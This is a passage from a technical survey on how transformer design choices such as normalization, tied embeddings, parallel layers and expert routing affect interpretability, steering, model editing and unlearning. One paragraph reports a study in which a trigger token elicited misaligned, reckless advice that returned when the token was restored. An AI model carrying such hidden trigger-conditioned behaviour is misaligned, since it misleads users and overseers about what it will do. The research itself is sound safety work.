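Kanavalau and colleagues offer a reason why the final normalization is the hardest to remove. With it in place, lengthening the last state does not change the logits. Without it, a model that already favours the right token can lower its loss by scaling up every logit. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 percent, and doubling both logits raises this to 98 percent. Training therefore keeps lengthening the state. Kanavalau and colleagues counter this with a penalty that keeps the state near a fixed length. The extra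 loss term used by Baroni and colleagues does not set an absolute length, which may have contributed to the overconfidence they found.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a removal of this kind from a model larger than GPT-2 XL or from a current model family. The team that ran the GPT-2 experiments began removing normalization from Pythia models but did not finish. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a model that is about the size of GPT-2 Small and has a modified form of attention. This used 1.3 billion tokens and raised the loss by 0.009. Kanavalau and colleagues also removed normalization gradually while training small models from scratch, with losses 0.7 to 1.8 percent higher, but these models had at most 30 million parameters and were trained only on simple stories. The conference version of the paper by Baroni and colleagues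 has the more cautious title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

The GPT-2 experiments evaluated attribution but not steering, editing or unlearning. Removing normalization should make steering more predictable, because adding a fixed vector would then change the next module's input by the same amount whatever the hidden state's norm. Results from a model without normalization may not apply to the original, because the extra training and the loss of the confidence neurons also changed how the model works.

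### Normalization and memorized labels

Singhal and Kim kept LayerNorm's division by $\sigma$ and removed the learned scale $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$, which Baroni and colleagues had kept. They studied 13 models, seven with pre-norm and six with post-norm, on three text and three image classification datasets. In each dataset they gave 1 percent of the training examples a wrong label at random. A model that assigns one of these examples its wrong label must have memorized it. They trained each model until it fitted the training set perfectly, then compared versions with and without $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

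In the post-norm models, removing normalization left test accuracy intact and reduced memorization, and the models predicted the true labels for many of the mislabelled examples. In the pre-norm models, it lowered test accuracy and widened the gap between training and test accuracy. These models still predicted many of the wrong labels, and when they stopped predicting one, they often predicted another wrong label instead. Removing normalization from the early layers had the largest effect in both groups.

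Placement is a plausible cause, but the groups differ in other ways. All six post-norm models are text encoders related to BERT, while the pre-norm group consists of image models, text generators and one text encoder. That encoder is a pre-norm version of RoBERTa, so it and the standard RoBERTa are the closest to a matched pair. The damage to pre-norm models is somewhat surprising because the weight matrix after each normalization could absorb $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Removing these parameters therefore doesn't reduce the models' capacity, so the harm must come from how the models train without them.

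The study is only indirect evidence for a developer who wants a model that forgets easily. Singhal and Kim changed what models memorized during training, whereas unlearning removes something from a finished model. Their wrong labels were arbitrary, confined to single examples and in conflict with everything else the model had learned, so a correct answer was available once the memorized one was gone. A dangerous fact in a language model is usually true, appears in many documents and fits with related knowledge that should stay. A direct test would apply the same unlearning method to matched pre-norm and post-norm language models, then check what each still reveals under repeated sampling or after further training.

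## Tied and untied token embeddings

A transformer uses its vocabulary twice, reading tokens in through the embedding matrix $W_E$ and scoring them as predictions through the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Some models learn two separate matrices, while others tie them, so that one matrix does both jobs:

$$W_U = W_E^{T}.$$

In a tied model, the vector that represents "Seattle" in a prompt is also used to score "Seattle" as the next token. Tying saves parameters, and it seems to give the model's input and output a shared vocabulary space, which should make internal states easier to read. But editing the vector for one use also changes it for the other.

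### Savings and current practice

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended tying for recurrent networks, where it lowered perplexity and reduced the number of parameters. The reduction matters most in small models, because the layers grow much faster with model size than the token matrices. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the untied Pythia series, the input and output token matrices hold 73.4 percent of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and 9.2 percent in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Tying would remove one of these matrices, cutting over a third of the smaller model's parameters but less than 5 percent of the larger one's.

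Many developers therefore tie embeddings only in their small models. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. Llama 3.2 ties them at 1 and 3 billion, while Llama 3.1 8B does not, as *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. OLMo 2 and 3 use untied embeddings at every size. The Gemma family tied them at every size through Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has an unusually large vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a second matrix would add about 1.4 billion parameters to its 27-billion-parameter model.

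### Does tying make internal states easier to read?

The logit lens may fail in early layers even when the input and output embeddings are tied. Just after the lookup, the stream at a token $t$ is its embedding $e_t$, ignoring positional information. In a tied model, the lens then scores each token $u$ by $e_t\cdot e_u$, apart from normalization. If the vectors have similar lengths, $t$ itself gets the highest score, so the lens returns the input token. The scores are also symmetric. "York" scores the same after "New" as "New" does after "York", so any difference between the two orders has to come from the layers.

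This would explain why the lens so often returned the input token in BLOOM and OPT 125M. Both models must tie their embeddings, because their total parameter counts are too small to include a second token matrix. OPT 125M has about 85 million parameters in its layers and 39 million in one token matrix, and the 560-million-parameter BLOOM has about 302 million and 257 million. GPT-Neo-2.7B also ties its embeddings, and in an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

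But GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, and the lens works reasonably well on it. Tying makes the failure possible, and whether it occurs probably depends on how soon the layers remove the current token from the stream. Tying might also help explain why the lens gives nearly all the probability to one token in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, if that token is the input token.

### Which job shapes the shared matrix

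Lopardo and colleagues asked whether a tied matrix is more similar to the input matrix or the output matrix of a comparable untied model. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one. They then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the tied model. The two Qwen models have different widths, so for that pair they instead measured the share of each token's ten nearest neighbours that two matrices have in common.

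| Tied model | Untied model | Similarity to untied output | Similarity to untied input | Neighbours shared with output (%) | Neighbours shared with input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 | 73.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 | 40.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | – | – | 71.0 | 36.6 |

The tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix more closely than its input matrix in all three pairs. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than tying. The two OLMo runs share an architecture but used different versions of the training data, GPT-Neo and Pythia share their data but come from different model series, and the Qwen models differ in size. Because all three pairs agree, it is unlikely that any one of these differences explains the result. Press and Wolf had found the same bias in recurrent networks.

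Tuned lens results go against the idea of a convenient common space. At the input layer, the lens's predictions differed from the model's final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The difference between tied and untied models was larger in the other pairs, at about 17 bits for GPT-Neo (tied) against 7 for Pythia (untied), and 25 against 12 for the Qwen models. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the early layers of tied models contribute less effectively to the residual stream, although they acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

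The largest of these figures call for caution. A uniform guess over Qwen3's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a divergence of at most about 17 bits, so a lens that scores 25 bits does worse than guessing uniformly and is probably poorly fitted. Belrose and colleagues initialize each layer's correction to the identity, so in a tied model the lens starts out confidently predicting the input token. If Lopardo and colleagues did the same, part of the gap may come from a worse starting point rather than less useful early layers.

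Their explanation for the bias is that the output job supplies most of the training signal. For a text whose next token is $o$, the gradients of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the scoring vectors, as Press and Wolf derived them, are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_o} = (p_o-1)\,s, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = p_k\,s \quad (k\neq o),$$

where $w_k$ is the scoring vector of token $k$, $p_k$ its predicted probability and $s$ the normalized final state. Every scoring vector therefore receives an update at every step, while an input vector receives one only when its token occurs in the text. A tied vector receives the sum of both. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B and recorded the two parts separately, the output side accounted for about 70 percent of the gradient over the first 1,000 steps.

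To test whether this imbalance causes the bias, they multiplied the input gradients by five and trained for 10,000 steps. Similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are very small and come from one run per setting. Given the 70 to 30 split, multiplying by five should have made the input gradients larger than the output gradients, yet the tied matrix was still more similar to the output matrix. Total gradient size therefore seems to explain only a little of the bias. The number of updates may matter more, since rare tokens receive few input updates to multiply but count as much as common ones in the similarity score. Scaling the gradients did not consistently improve benchmark results, and perplexity rose from 35.7 to 36.6.

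Tokens that never occur in training show the effect of the output gradient alone. In an untied model, their input vectors receive no gradient. In a tied model, the output gradient pushes them in much the same direction, so they can become nearly identical. *To See the Unseen* (2026) studies this collapse in tied transformers, including Gemma 3, which has 99 deliberately unused tokens. An unused token is a poor starting point for a new concept, because the model can barely distinguish it from the others.

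Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, propose a stricter form of tying, partly to make logit-lens readings and edits more predictable, though they did not test editing. In their design, scoring every token against a hidden state and then summing the token embeddings weighted by those scores returns the original state exactly, while ordinary tying returns a distorted version. The design lowered perplexity in most cases when they continued training existing models, but in models trained from scratch it raised perplexity from 18 to 50 at 0.3 billion parameters and from 18 to 65 at 1.2 billion. Freezing may account for much of this increase, because by default they freeze the shared token matrix at its starting values, which are random in a new model.

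### What an edit to one token's vector does

Let $e_t$ be the vector with which a model reads token $t$, and $w_t$ the one with which it scores $t$. Adding $\delta$ to $w_t$ changes the logit of $t$ by $s\cdot\delta$ at every position in every text, and leaves all other logits alone. Adding $\delta$ to $e_t$ has no effect on a text without $t$. Where $t$ does occur, the change can alter the logits of all tokens from that position on. A tied model always makes both changes, so for small $\delta$ the logit of a token $u$ changes by about

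$$(J\delta)\cdot w_u + [u=t]\; s\cdot\delta.$$

$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the embedding of $t$, and it is zero if $t$ has not occurred. The bracket is 1 when $u$ is the edited token and 0 otherwise.

In a toy model with no layers, the final state after a token is that token's embedding. The first coordinate stands for astronomy and the second for chemistry. "Mercury" has the vector $(2,1)$, "planet" has $(1,0)$ and "metal" has $(0,1)$. A question about the solar system produces the state $(1,0)$. A researcher changes the vector for "Mercury" to $(0,1)$ to stop the model from answering "Mercury" to such questions.

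| Vector changed | Score of "Mercury" after the question | Score of "planet" after "Mercury" | Score of "metal" after "Mercury" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Scoring vector only (untied) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading vector only (untied) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared vector (tied) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the scoring vector blocks the answer in both models. In the untied model, this doesn't affect how the model interprets "Mercury" when it appears in a text, but in the tied model it also makes the model interpret "Mercury" only as a metal, even in texts unrelated to the question.

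A researcher can untie a finished model by copying the shared matrix and using one copy for the input embeddings and the other for the output embeddings. This doesn't change the model's outputs, and the researcher can then edit each copy separately. Editing a single token requires only one extra vector, a copy of that token's embedding. Tying therefore restricts editing less than it first appears to, as long as the researcher notices that the embeddings are tied.

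### Unlearning

The double effect can also arise when nobody sets out to edit an embedding. Gradient ascent reverses the training update. If it covers the token matrix, each step of size $\eta$ changes the scoring vector of the unwanted token by

$$-\eta\,(1-p_o)\,s.$$

The factor $1-p_o$ is 0.1 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, and it rises to 0.9 once the probability has fallen to 0.1. Each step therefore moves the vector much further just as the forgetting succeeds. In a tied model, this vector is also the token's input embedding, so the input embedding moves by the same amount. Unlearning that Seattle is the home of the Space Needle could damage how the model processes other sentences about Seattle. Freezing the token matrix prevents this direct damage.

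Some methods, including RMU, leave the matrix alone anyway. Another, *REVS* (2024), lowers the rank of a sensitive token by editing the feed-forward weights that contribute most to producing it. In *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), "token-level unlearning" means weighting the forget loss separately for each token, not editing the tokens' vectors.

Changing a token's scoring vector would be a shallow form of unlearning. The model could no longer easily produce the token, but it could still describe the same thing in other words or spell it with smaller tokens. Damaging the reading vector as well might make the forgetting more thorough, because the model would be worse at recognizing the subject in a question. But this could also affect other subjects, because one token often refers to several, as "Mercury" does to the planet and the metal.

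### Steering with unembedding vectors

The simplest way to raise a token's score is to add its scoring vector $w_t$ to the residual stream. Near the output, this raises the score by an amount proportional to $w_t\cdot w_t$, and also raises the scores of tokens with similar vectors. In a tied model, $w_t$ is also the input embedding of $t$, so adding it near the input may make later layers respond as though $t$ had just appeared in the text.

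Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, observed both behaviours in Gemma 2, which ties its embeddings. They steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set, and labelled each feature using the logit lens. Strongly amplifying a layer-8 feature labelled "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 feature labelled "hair" made the model write about hair. Features in the first half of the network mostly matched the tokens that activated them, while those in the last third mostly promoted the tokens in their logit-lens labels. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output raised the steering score at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.293 to 0.546, on a scale from 0 to 2.

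Early layers in any transformer carry information about the current token, but tying may explain why these early features could be identified using the output matrix. Arad and colleagues did not examine the role of tying. In an untied model, a feature that detects "primary" might decode to unrelated tokens through the output matrix, and the embedding matrix would work better for identifying it. Untied models also let researchers choose between using $e_t$ to imitate reading a token and $w_t$ to promote it.

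The same ambiguity applies to weight edits. *Backward Lens* (2024) edits a fact by adding the new answer's scoring vector to a feed-forward matrix. In a tied model, that vector is also the answer's input embedding, so the layers above the edit receive a vector that normally indicates that the model has just read the answer.

### Experiments that come close

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, steered Gemma-3-4B by adding new words to its vocabulary. They trained only each new word's input vector, using examples of a concept such as very short or flattering answers. Using the new word in a request closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, averaged over seven concepts. Gemma 3 ties its input and output embeddings, but the method did not allow the model to generate the new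 words, so their vectors served only as inputs.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, came closer to unlearning through embeddings. They trained a new token to stand for an unwanted behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of that behaviour with the token as the system prompt, and removed the token's vectors before deployment. When they used an ordinary English label instead of a new token, a user who typed the label got misaligned answers from Qwen3.6-27B to 32 percent of unrelated questions, compared with 0.1 percent when they used the token and removed it. The behaviour returned when they restored the token, so the method had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

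In the study, the new token had one vector for reading and another for scoring, which are the same vector in a tied model. The frozen models easily recognized the behaviour from the token but had more trouble producing the token as a name for the behaviour, especially Gemma-4-31B. Using one vector for both purposes could explain Gemma's difficulty if Gemma 4 ties its embeddings as its predecessors did, but the three models in the study differ in too many ways to test this.

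No published experiment up to early December 2026 appears to compare embedding edits or embedding-based unlearning in tied and untied models. A researcher could make a first comparison without new training by copying a tied model's matrix so that input and output have separate copies, making the same edit to one copy or both, and measuring the damage to other texts that contain the edited token. This would isolate the effect of changing the input and output embeddings together, but only matched training runs could show whether models trained with separate matrices are easier to edit.

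## Attention and feed-forward parts in parallel

In the standard layer, attention writes to the residual stream and the feed-forward part then reads the result. A parallel layer gives both parts the same input and adds their outputs to the stream together. If $x$ is the stream entering the layer and $x'$ the stream leaving it, the sequential design computes

$$y = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1\,x), \qquad x' = y + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}_2\,y),$$

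while the parallel design computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1\,x) + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}_2\,x).$$

EleutherAI used parallel layers in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the Pythia series, and Google used them in PaLM. Cohere used them in Command A because they perform as well as sequential ones and are faster, according to the model's technical report, *Command A* (2025). Cohere kept the layout in the multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters introduced in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026).

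### What the feed-forward part no longer reads

Suppose a feed-forward unit should recognize the Space Needle at the token "Needle". It fires with strength $\max(0,\, s + n - 1)$, where $n$ is 1 if the current token is "Needle" and $s$ is 1 if attention has brought in "Space" from the token before. In a sequential layer, attention can set $s$ to 1 before the unit reads the stream, so the unit can fire in the same layer. In a parallel layer, the unit reads the stream before attention has added anything, so $s$ is still 0 and the unit does not fire. A similar unit one layer higher could recognize the Space Needle.

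The feed-forward part receives $x + a$ in a sequential block but only $x$ in a parallel one, where $x$ is the block's input and $a$ is the attention output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) show in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* that the feed-forward outputs differ by approximately $J_F\,a$, where $J_F$ is the feed-forward part's Jacobian. The term lost in the parallel block is therefore large only where the feed-forward part is sensitive to the attention output.

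They measured this sensitivity in each layer of several trained models, then switched some sequential layers to the parallel form without retraining:

| Model | Layers switched | Sensitivity of these layers | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 18 of 36 | Lowest | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4 of 36 | Highest | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | Lowest | 0.009 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 32 | Highest | 0.71 |

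A rise of 0.71 roughly doubles perplexity. These models depend heavily on the link in a few layers and hardly at all in many others. The test doesn't measure what a model loses when trained in parallel form from the start, since such a model can learn to spread the same computation over two layers.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, cut the link from attention to the feed-forward part in every layer of a trained GPT-2. Perplexity rose sharply, but much less than when they removed attention altogether. They then designed a model in which every later feed-forward part reads the first layer's attention output instead of its own layer's. This model reached lower perplexity than the sequential baseline. Patching the first layer's attention output in this model would directly change the input of every later feed-forward part, so the effect could be hard to confine.

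### Fewer paths, almost as many connections

To count the routes a signal can take through a layer, we can leave out normalization and treat attention and the feed-forward part as linear maps $A$ and $F$. The sequential layer is then

$$(I+F)(I+A) = I + A + F + FA,$$

which has four paths, while the parallel layer is $I + A + F$, which has three. A stack of $L$ layers has $4^L$ paths in the first design and $3^L$ in the second. For twelve layers this is about 16.8 million against 531,441. (The earlier count of 4,096 treated each layer as a single module.) For GPT-J's 28 layers, the parallel design has about 3,150 times fewer paths than a sequential model of the same depth, and the longest path passes through 28 modules instead of 56.

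This makes attribution easier only for methods that follow whole paths. Many methods instead score direct connections between modules, and parallel layers remove few of those. In a sequential model with 56 modules, each module can read the output of every earlier one, which gives 1,540 connections. The parallel version loses only the connection from attention to feed-forward within each layer, so 1,512 remain. For example, the feed-forward part of layer 6 can still read the attention output of layer 5.

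The gain is clearer within a single layer. Removing attention from a parallel layer changes the stream at the end of that layer by exactly the attention output. In a sequential layer, the change also includes the feed-forward part's response, which may cancel some of the loss. Self-repair in a parallel model therefore has to come from later layers or the final normalization. Gupta and colleagues found self-repair in the Pythia models, which are parallel, so it doesn't seem to need the feed-forward part to respond to attention in the same layer.

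Some tools depend on attention running before the feed-forward part. Oskin left the GPT-NeoX family, including Pythia, out of his study because every reading in it assumes that the feed-forward part receives what attention has just written. One of these readings compares the stream entering a layer's attention with the stream entering its feed-forward part, and treats the difference as the context that attention delivered. In a parallel layer, the same stream enters both parts, so the comparison can't reveal what attention delivered. The method would have to compare the stream entering one layer with the stream entering the next, and that difference also includes the feed-forward output.

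### Where to probe and steer

A sequential layer updates the residual stream twice, so a model with $L$ layers has $2L$ states to probe, while a parallel model has only $L$, as Vigneaux and colleagues note. GPT-J therefore has 28 instead of 56. A researcher could still compute $x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1 x)$ in a parallel layer and train a probe on it, but no module takes that sum as input. The probe might find the full name "Space Needle" there even though the layer's feed-forward part has received only "Needle".

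A parallel layer also lacks this intermediate point for steering. In a sequential layer, a vector added to $y$ affects the feed-forward part but not that layer's attention, which has already run. In a parallel layer, a vector added to $x$ affects both. To steer the feed-forward part and all later layers without affecting attention in a parallel layer, a researcher can add the vector to the feed-forward part's input, before normalization, and add it again to the stream at the end of the layer. Some parallel models, including Tiny Aya, normalize the stream once for both parts, so the researcher first has to give the feed-forward part a separate copy of the stream to normalize.

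Most steering methods add their vector between layers, so they run on parallel models unchanged, but the model's response may differ. For a small vector $v$ added before a layer, the sequential design produces $v + Av + Fv + FAv$. The parallel design omits the last term, which is the feed-forward part's response to the change in attention's output. If such responses are a main reason why early writes lose their direction, steering vectors should keep more of their direction in parallel models. Oskin's survival measurement could test this, since it needs only the final state with and without the added vector.

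### Edits without the same layer's attention

ROME and MEMIT find a fact by its key, the vector that enters the second feed-forward matrix at the last token of the subject's name. With $W_{in}$ for the first feed-forward matrix and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function, the keys in the two designs are

$$k_{\text{seq}} = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\mathrm{LN}(x+a)\big), \qquad k_{\text{par}} = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big).$$

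ROME and MEMIT both record the key while the model runs, so they need no new formula for parallel layers. The ROME paper mentions that its methods also apply to models with such layers, and the MEMIT paper writes the layer in its parallel form throughout.

The choice of layer may still have to change. If attention first brings "Space" to the token "Needle" in layer 5, the key in a sequential layer 5 can represent the whole name, but the key in a parallel layer 5 represents "Needle" without "Space". An edit there could affect any other name that ends in "Needle", so the earliest safe layer would be layer 6. The usual settings allow for this, because MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 of GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers.

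Meng and colleagues used these settings to write 10,000 false facts into each model. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The third shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, which the edits should not affect.

| Model | Edited statement (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
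| GPT-J after MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX before editing | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX after MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

Editing at this scale therefore doesn't require the link between attention and the feed-forward part within a layer. We can't tell from these results whether removing the link makes editing easier or harder, because both models have parallel layers.

### Causal traces of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

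Meng and colleagues repeated their causal tracing on both models, using the prompts from the GPT-2 XL experiment that the larger models also answered correctly. The overall pattern was the same, with feed-forward parts having a large effect at the last token of the subject's name. In all three models, attention had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt.

The main difference from GPT-2 XL was in the first few layers, where attention at the end of the subject's name had a more visible effect. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They also suggest that a shallower model may have to assemble the name in only one or two layers. This is plausible for GPT-J, which has 28 layers compared with 48 in GPT-2 XL, but weak for GPT-NeoX, which has 44.

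The parallel layout is another possible cause, because a feed-forward part can use the name only if attention has delivered it in an earlier layer. But this would make attention necessary only one layer earlier, and early attention matters in sequential models too. In GPT-2, Kim and colleagues found that removing the first layer's attention raised perplexity far more than removing the attention of any later layer. They measured prediction on general text rather than recall of facts.

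The MEMIT paper examined the early attention effect in GPT-J more closely, using 501 facts that the model predicted correctly. As in ordinary causal tracing, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject's name and restored one state at its last token. In separate tests, they also held that token's attention or feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, so that those parts could not respond to the restored state. Blocking attention barely changed the results, but blocking the feed-forward parts removed much of the benefit of restoring an early state. This loss shrank after layer 8, so they chose layers 3 to 8 for editing. GPT-2 XL had shown the same contrast.

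Meng and colleagues conclude that attention is not an important mediator of factual recall at this token, and that the early effect probably reflects GPT-J assembling the name. The test is good evidence that feed-forward parts retrieve the fact once the name is assembled, but weaker evidence that attention is unimportant for assembling it. A restored state already contains whatever attention collected in the layers below it. The other tokens of the name stay corrupted, so attention in the layers above has little correct information left to collect, and blocking it would change little even if it normally assembles the name. The test therefore doesn't show that an editor can ignore where attention assembles the name.

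Later experiments on these models, including the 2024 comparison of key and value edits in GPT-J and the self-repair tests on Pythia, did not isolate the effect of the layout. Comparing GPT-J or GPT-NeoX with GPT-2 XL can't isolate it either. The two EleutherAI models are 4 to 13 times larger and were trained on a different collection of text. They encode word positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares, whereas GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. They also have separate input and output embeddings, while GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for both. Any of these differences could change where a model assembles names or how well an edit works.

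### A matched training run

Researchers have already trained suitable pairs of models for another purpose. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder-Residual*, compared layouts that speed up models running on several processors. They trained sequential and parallel models from scratch at two sizes, each on 100 billion tokens of the same dataset:

| Parameters | Layout | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) | Perplexity |
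|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | Sequential | 59.98 | 18.54 |
| 1.2 billion | Parallel | 58.75 | 18.95 |
| 3.5 billion | Sequential | 64.11 | 14.48 |
| 3.5 billion | Parallel | 63.03 | 14.96 |

The parallel models did slightly worse at both sizes, with perplexity 2 to 3 percent higher. Oskin's five successful baseline runs differed from one another by about as much through chance alone, although his models were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured quality and speed but did not test interventions.

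An intervention study would need several training runs of each layout, with the same depth, width, data order, position encoding, normalization and embeddings. The researchers would trace facts in both kinds of model and compare how much attention matters in the early layers. For editing, they would apply ROME and MEMIT at every layer and use a separate set of facts to choose the best layer for each model, because a fixed layer could favour one design. If it matters that the feed-forward part can't read the attention output from its own layer, the parallel models should do worse than the sequential ones at the earliest layers and about equally well higher up. For steering, the researchers would add vectors of the same relative length between layers and compare the effects at an equal rise in held-out loss.

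The parallel model also has half as many modules on its longest path, which could affect the results by itself. A sequential model with half as many layers, made wider to keep the parameter count equal, would help separate the effect of the shorter path from that of the missing connection between attention and feed-forward parts within a layer.

Converting a trained model would take less compute than training a new one. Zhang and colleagues converted the upper 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B to a related layout, in which each part runs without the output of the part just before it. The model's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 85.0 to 10.5 percent, then recovered to 86.8 percent after training on 3 billion tokens. They avoided the lower layers because changing those destroyed knowledge that was hard to recover without large-scale retraining. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, MEMIT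 edits only layers in the lower half, so converting only the upper half would leave the most relevant layers untested.

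## Expert routing and steering in mixture-of-experts models

In the designs covered so far, an added vector changes the activations a layer processes but not the weights it uses. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the vector can also change which weights the layer uses, because each layer selects a few feed-forward networks for each token based on the token's current state. Anyone steering such a model has to decide whether to preserve that selection or exploit it. This choice comes up often, since *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that all ten of the top-ranked models with published architectures were MoE models at the time of writing.

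### How the layer works

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. The router is a matrix $R$ with one row per expert. For a normalized state $h$, it computes one score per expert, $r = Rh$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, which form the set $S$, and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores:

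$$y = \sum_{i\in S} g_i\,f_i(h) + \sum_{s}f_s(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}.$$

The second sum covers shared experts, which some models run for every token. The weights $g_i$ add up to 1 here, but not in all models. OLMoE, for instance, computes weights over all experts and doesn't rescale those of the selected experts. The configurations in the table come from *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) and *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026).

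| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 1 |

### Routing shift

A routing shift occurs when an intervention changes the set of selected experts from $S$ to $S'$. The simplest measure is the overlap $|S\cap S'|/k$, the share of the original experts that still run. Replacing one expert of eight gives an overlap of 0.875. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared experts by the number in either set and gives 7/9, or 0.78, for the same change. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies the Jaccard measure to the word "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about a central bank, and finds an overlap of 14.3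 percent at the first two routing steps. Neither measure captures changes in the weights of experts that stay selected.

A small example shows why a shift matters. Take a state with three coordinates, $(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.5)$. Expert A's score is the first coordinate, expert B's score is the second, and the layer runs only the expert with the higher score. The third coordinate has no influence on the router. Expert A outputs twice the third coordinate, and expert B outputs the third coordinate with its sign reversed. A researcher now adds the vector $(0,1,1)$ with strength $\alpha$:

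| $\alpha$ | Score of A | Score of B | Expert selected | Output | Output with $(0,0,1)$ instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 | A | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.99 | A | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.01 | B | −0.71 | 1.42 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.10 | B | −0.80 | 1.60 |

The output rises smoothly until B overtakes A, then drops by about 2.1. Measurements at low strength would not predict the drop. The last column shows the effect of removing the part of the vector that influences the router.

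Real layers select several experts, which makes the jump smaller. When expert $m$ replaces expert $j$, the two have equal scores and so the same weight $g$, and the output jumps by $g\,(f_m(h)-f_j(h))$. The expert that drops out has the lowest weight, so $g$ is at most $1/k$ when the weights of the $k$ selected experts add up to 1. This limit is 1/2 in Mixtral and 1/8 in Qwen3-30B. A single swap should therefore do more harm in a model that selects few experts, although small jumps in many layers can add up.

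### Directions that don't affect the router

Because the scores are a linear function of $h$, any state splits exactly into two perpendicular parts. With $P$ for the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $R$,

$$h = Ph + (I-P)h, \qquad R\,(I-P)h = 0.$$

In six models, Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that influences which experts the router selects and a part that doesn't. The selected experts still process the second part.

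The router-visible part of the state is small. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer and states of 2,048 coordinates, so the rows of $R$ span at most 128 dimensions. Projecting these out of a steering vector leaves at least 1,920 dimensions, or 94 percent of the space. A random vector would keep a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with its original direction. A real steering vector may lose more, since Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where activations are largest.

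The projection protects routing in only one layer, because every layer has its own router. If the routers of 16 layers each used 128 different directions, together they would cover all 2,048, and no vector could be invisible to all of them. The router-visible part changes considerably from one layer to the next. Probes on the invisible part predicted the next layer's top expert with about 65 to 75 percent accuracy, compared with about 35 percent for probes on the visible part. So a change that doesn't affect one router may well change which experts are selected in the next layer.

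### RARE: steering with the routing held fixed

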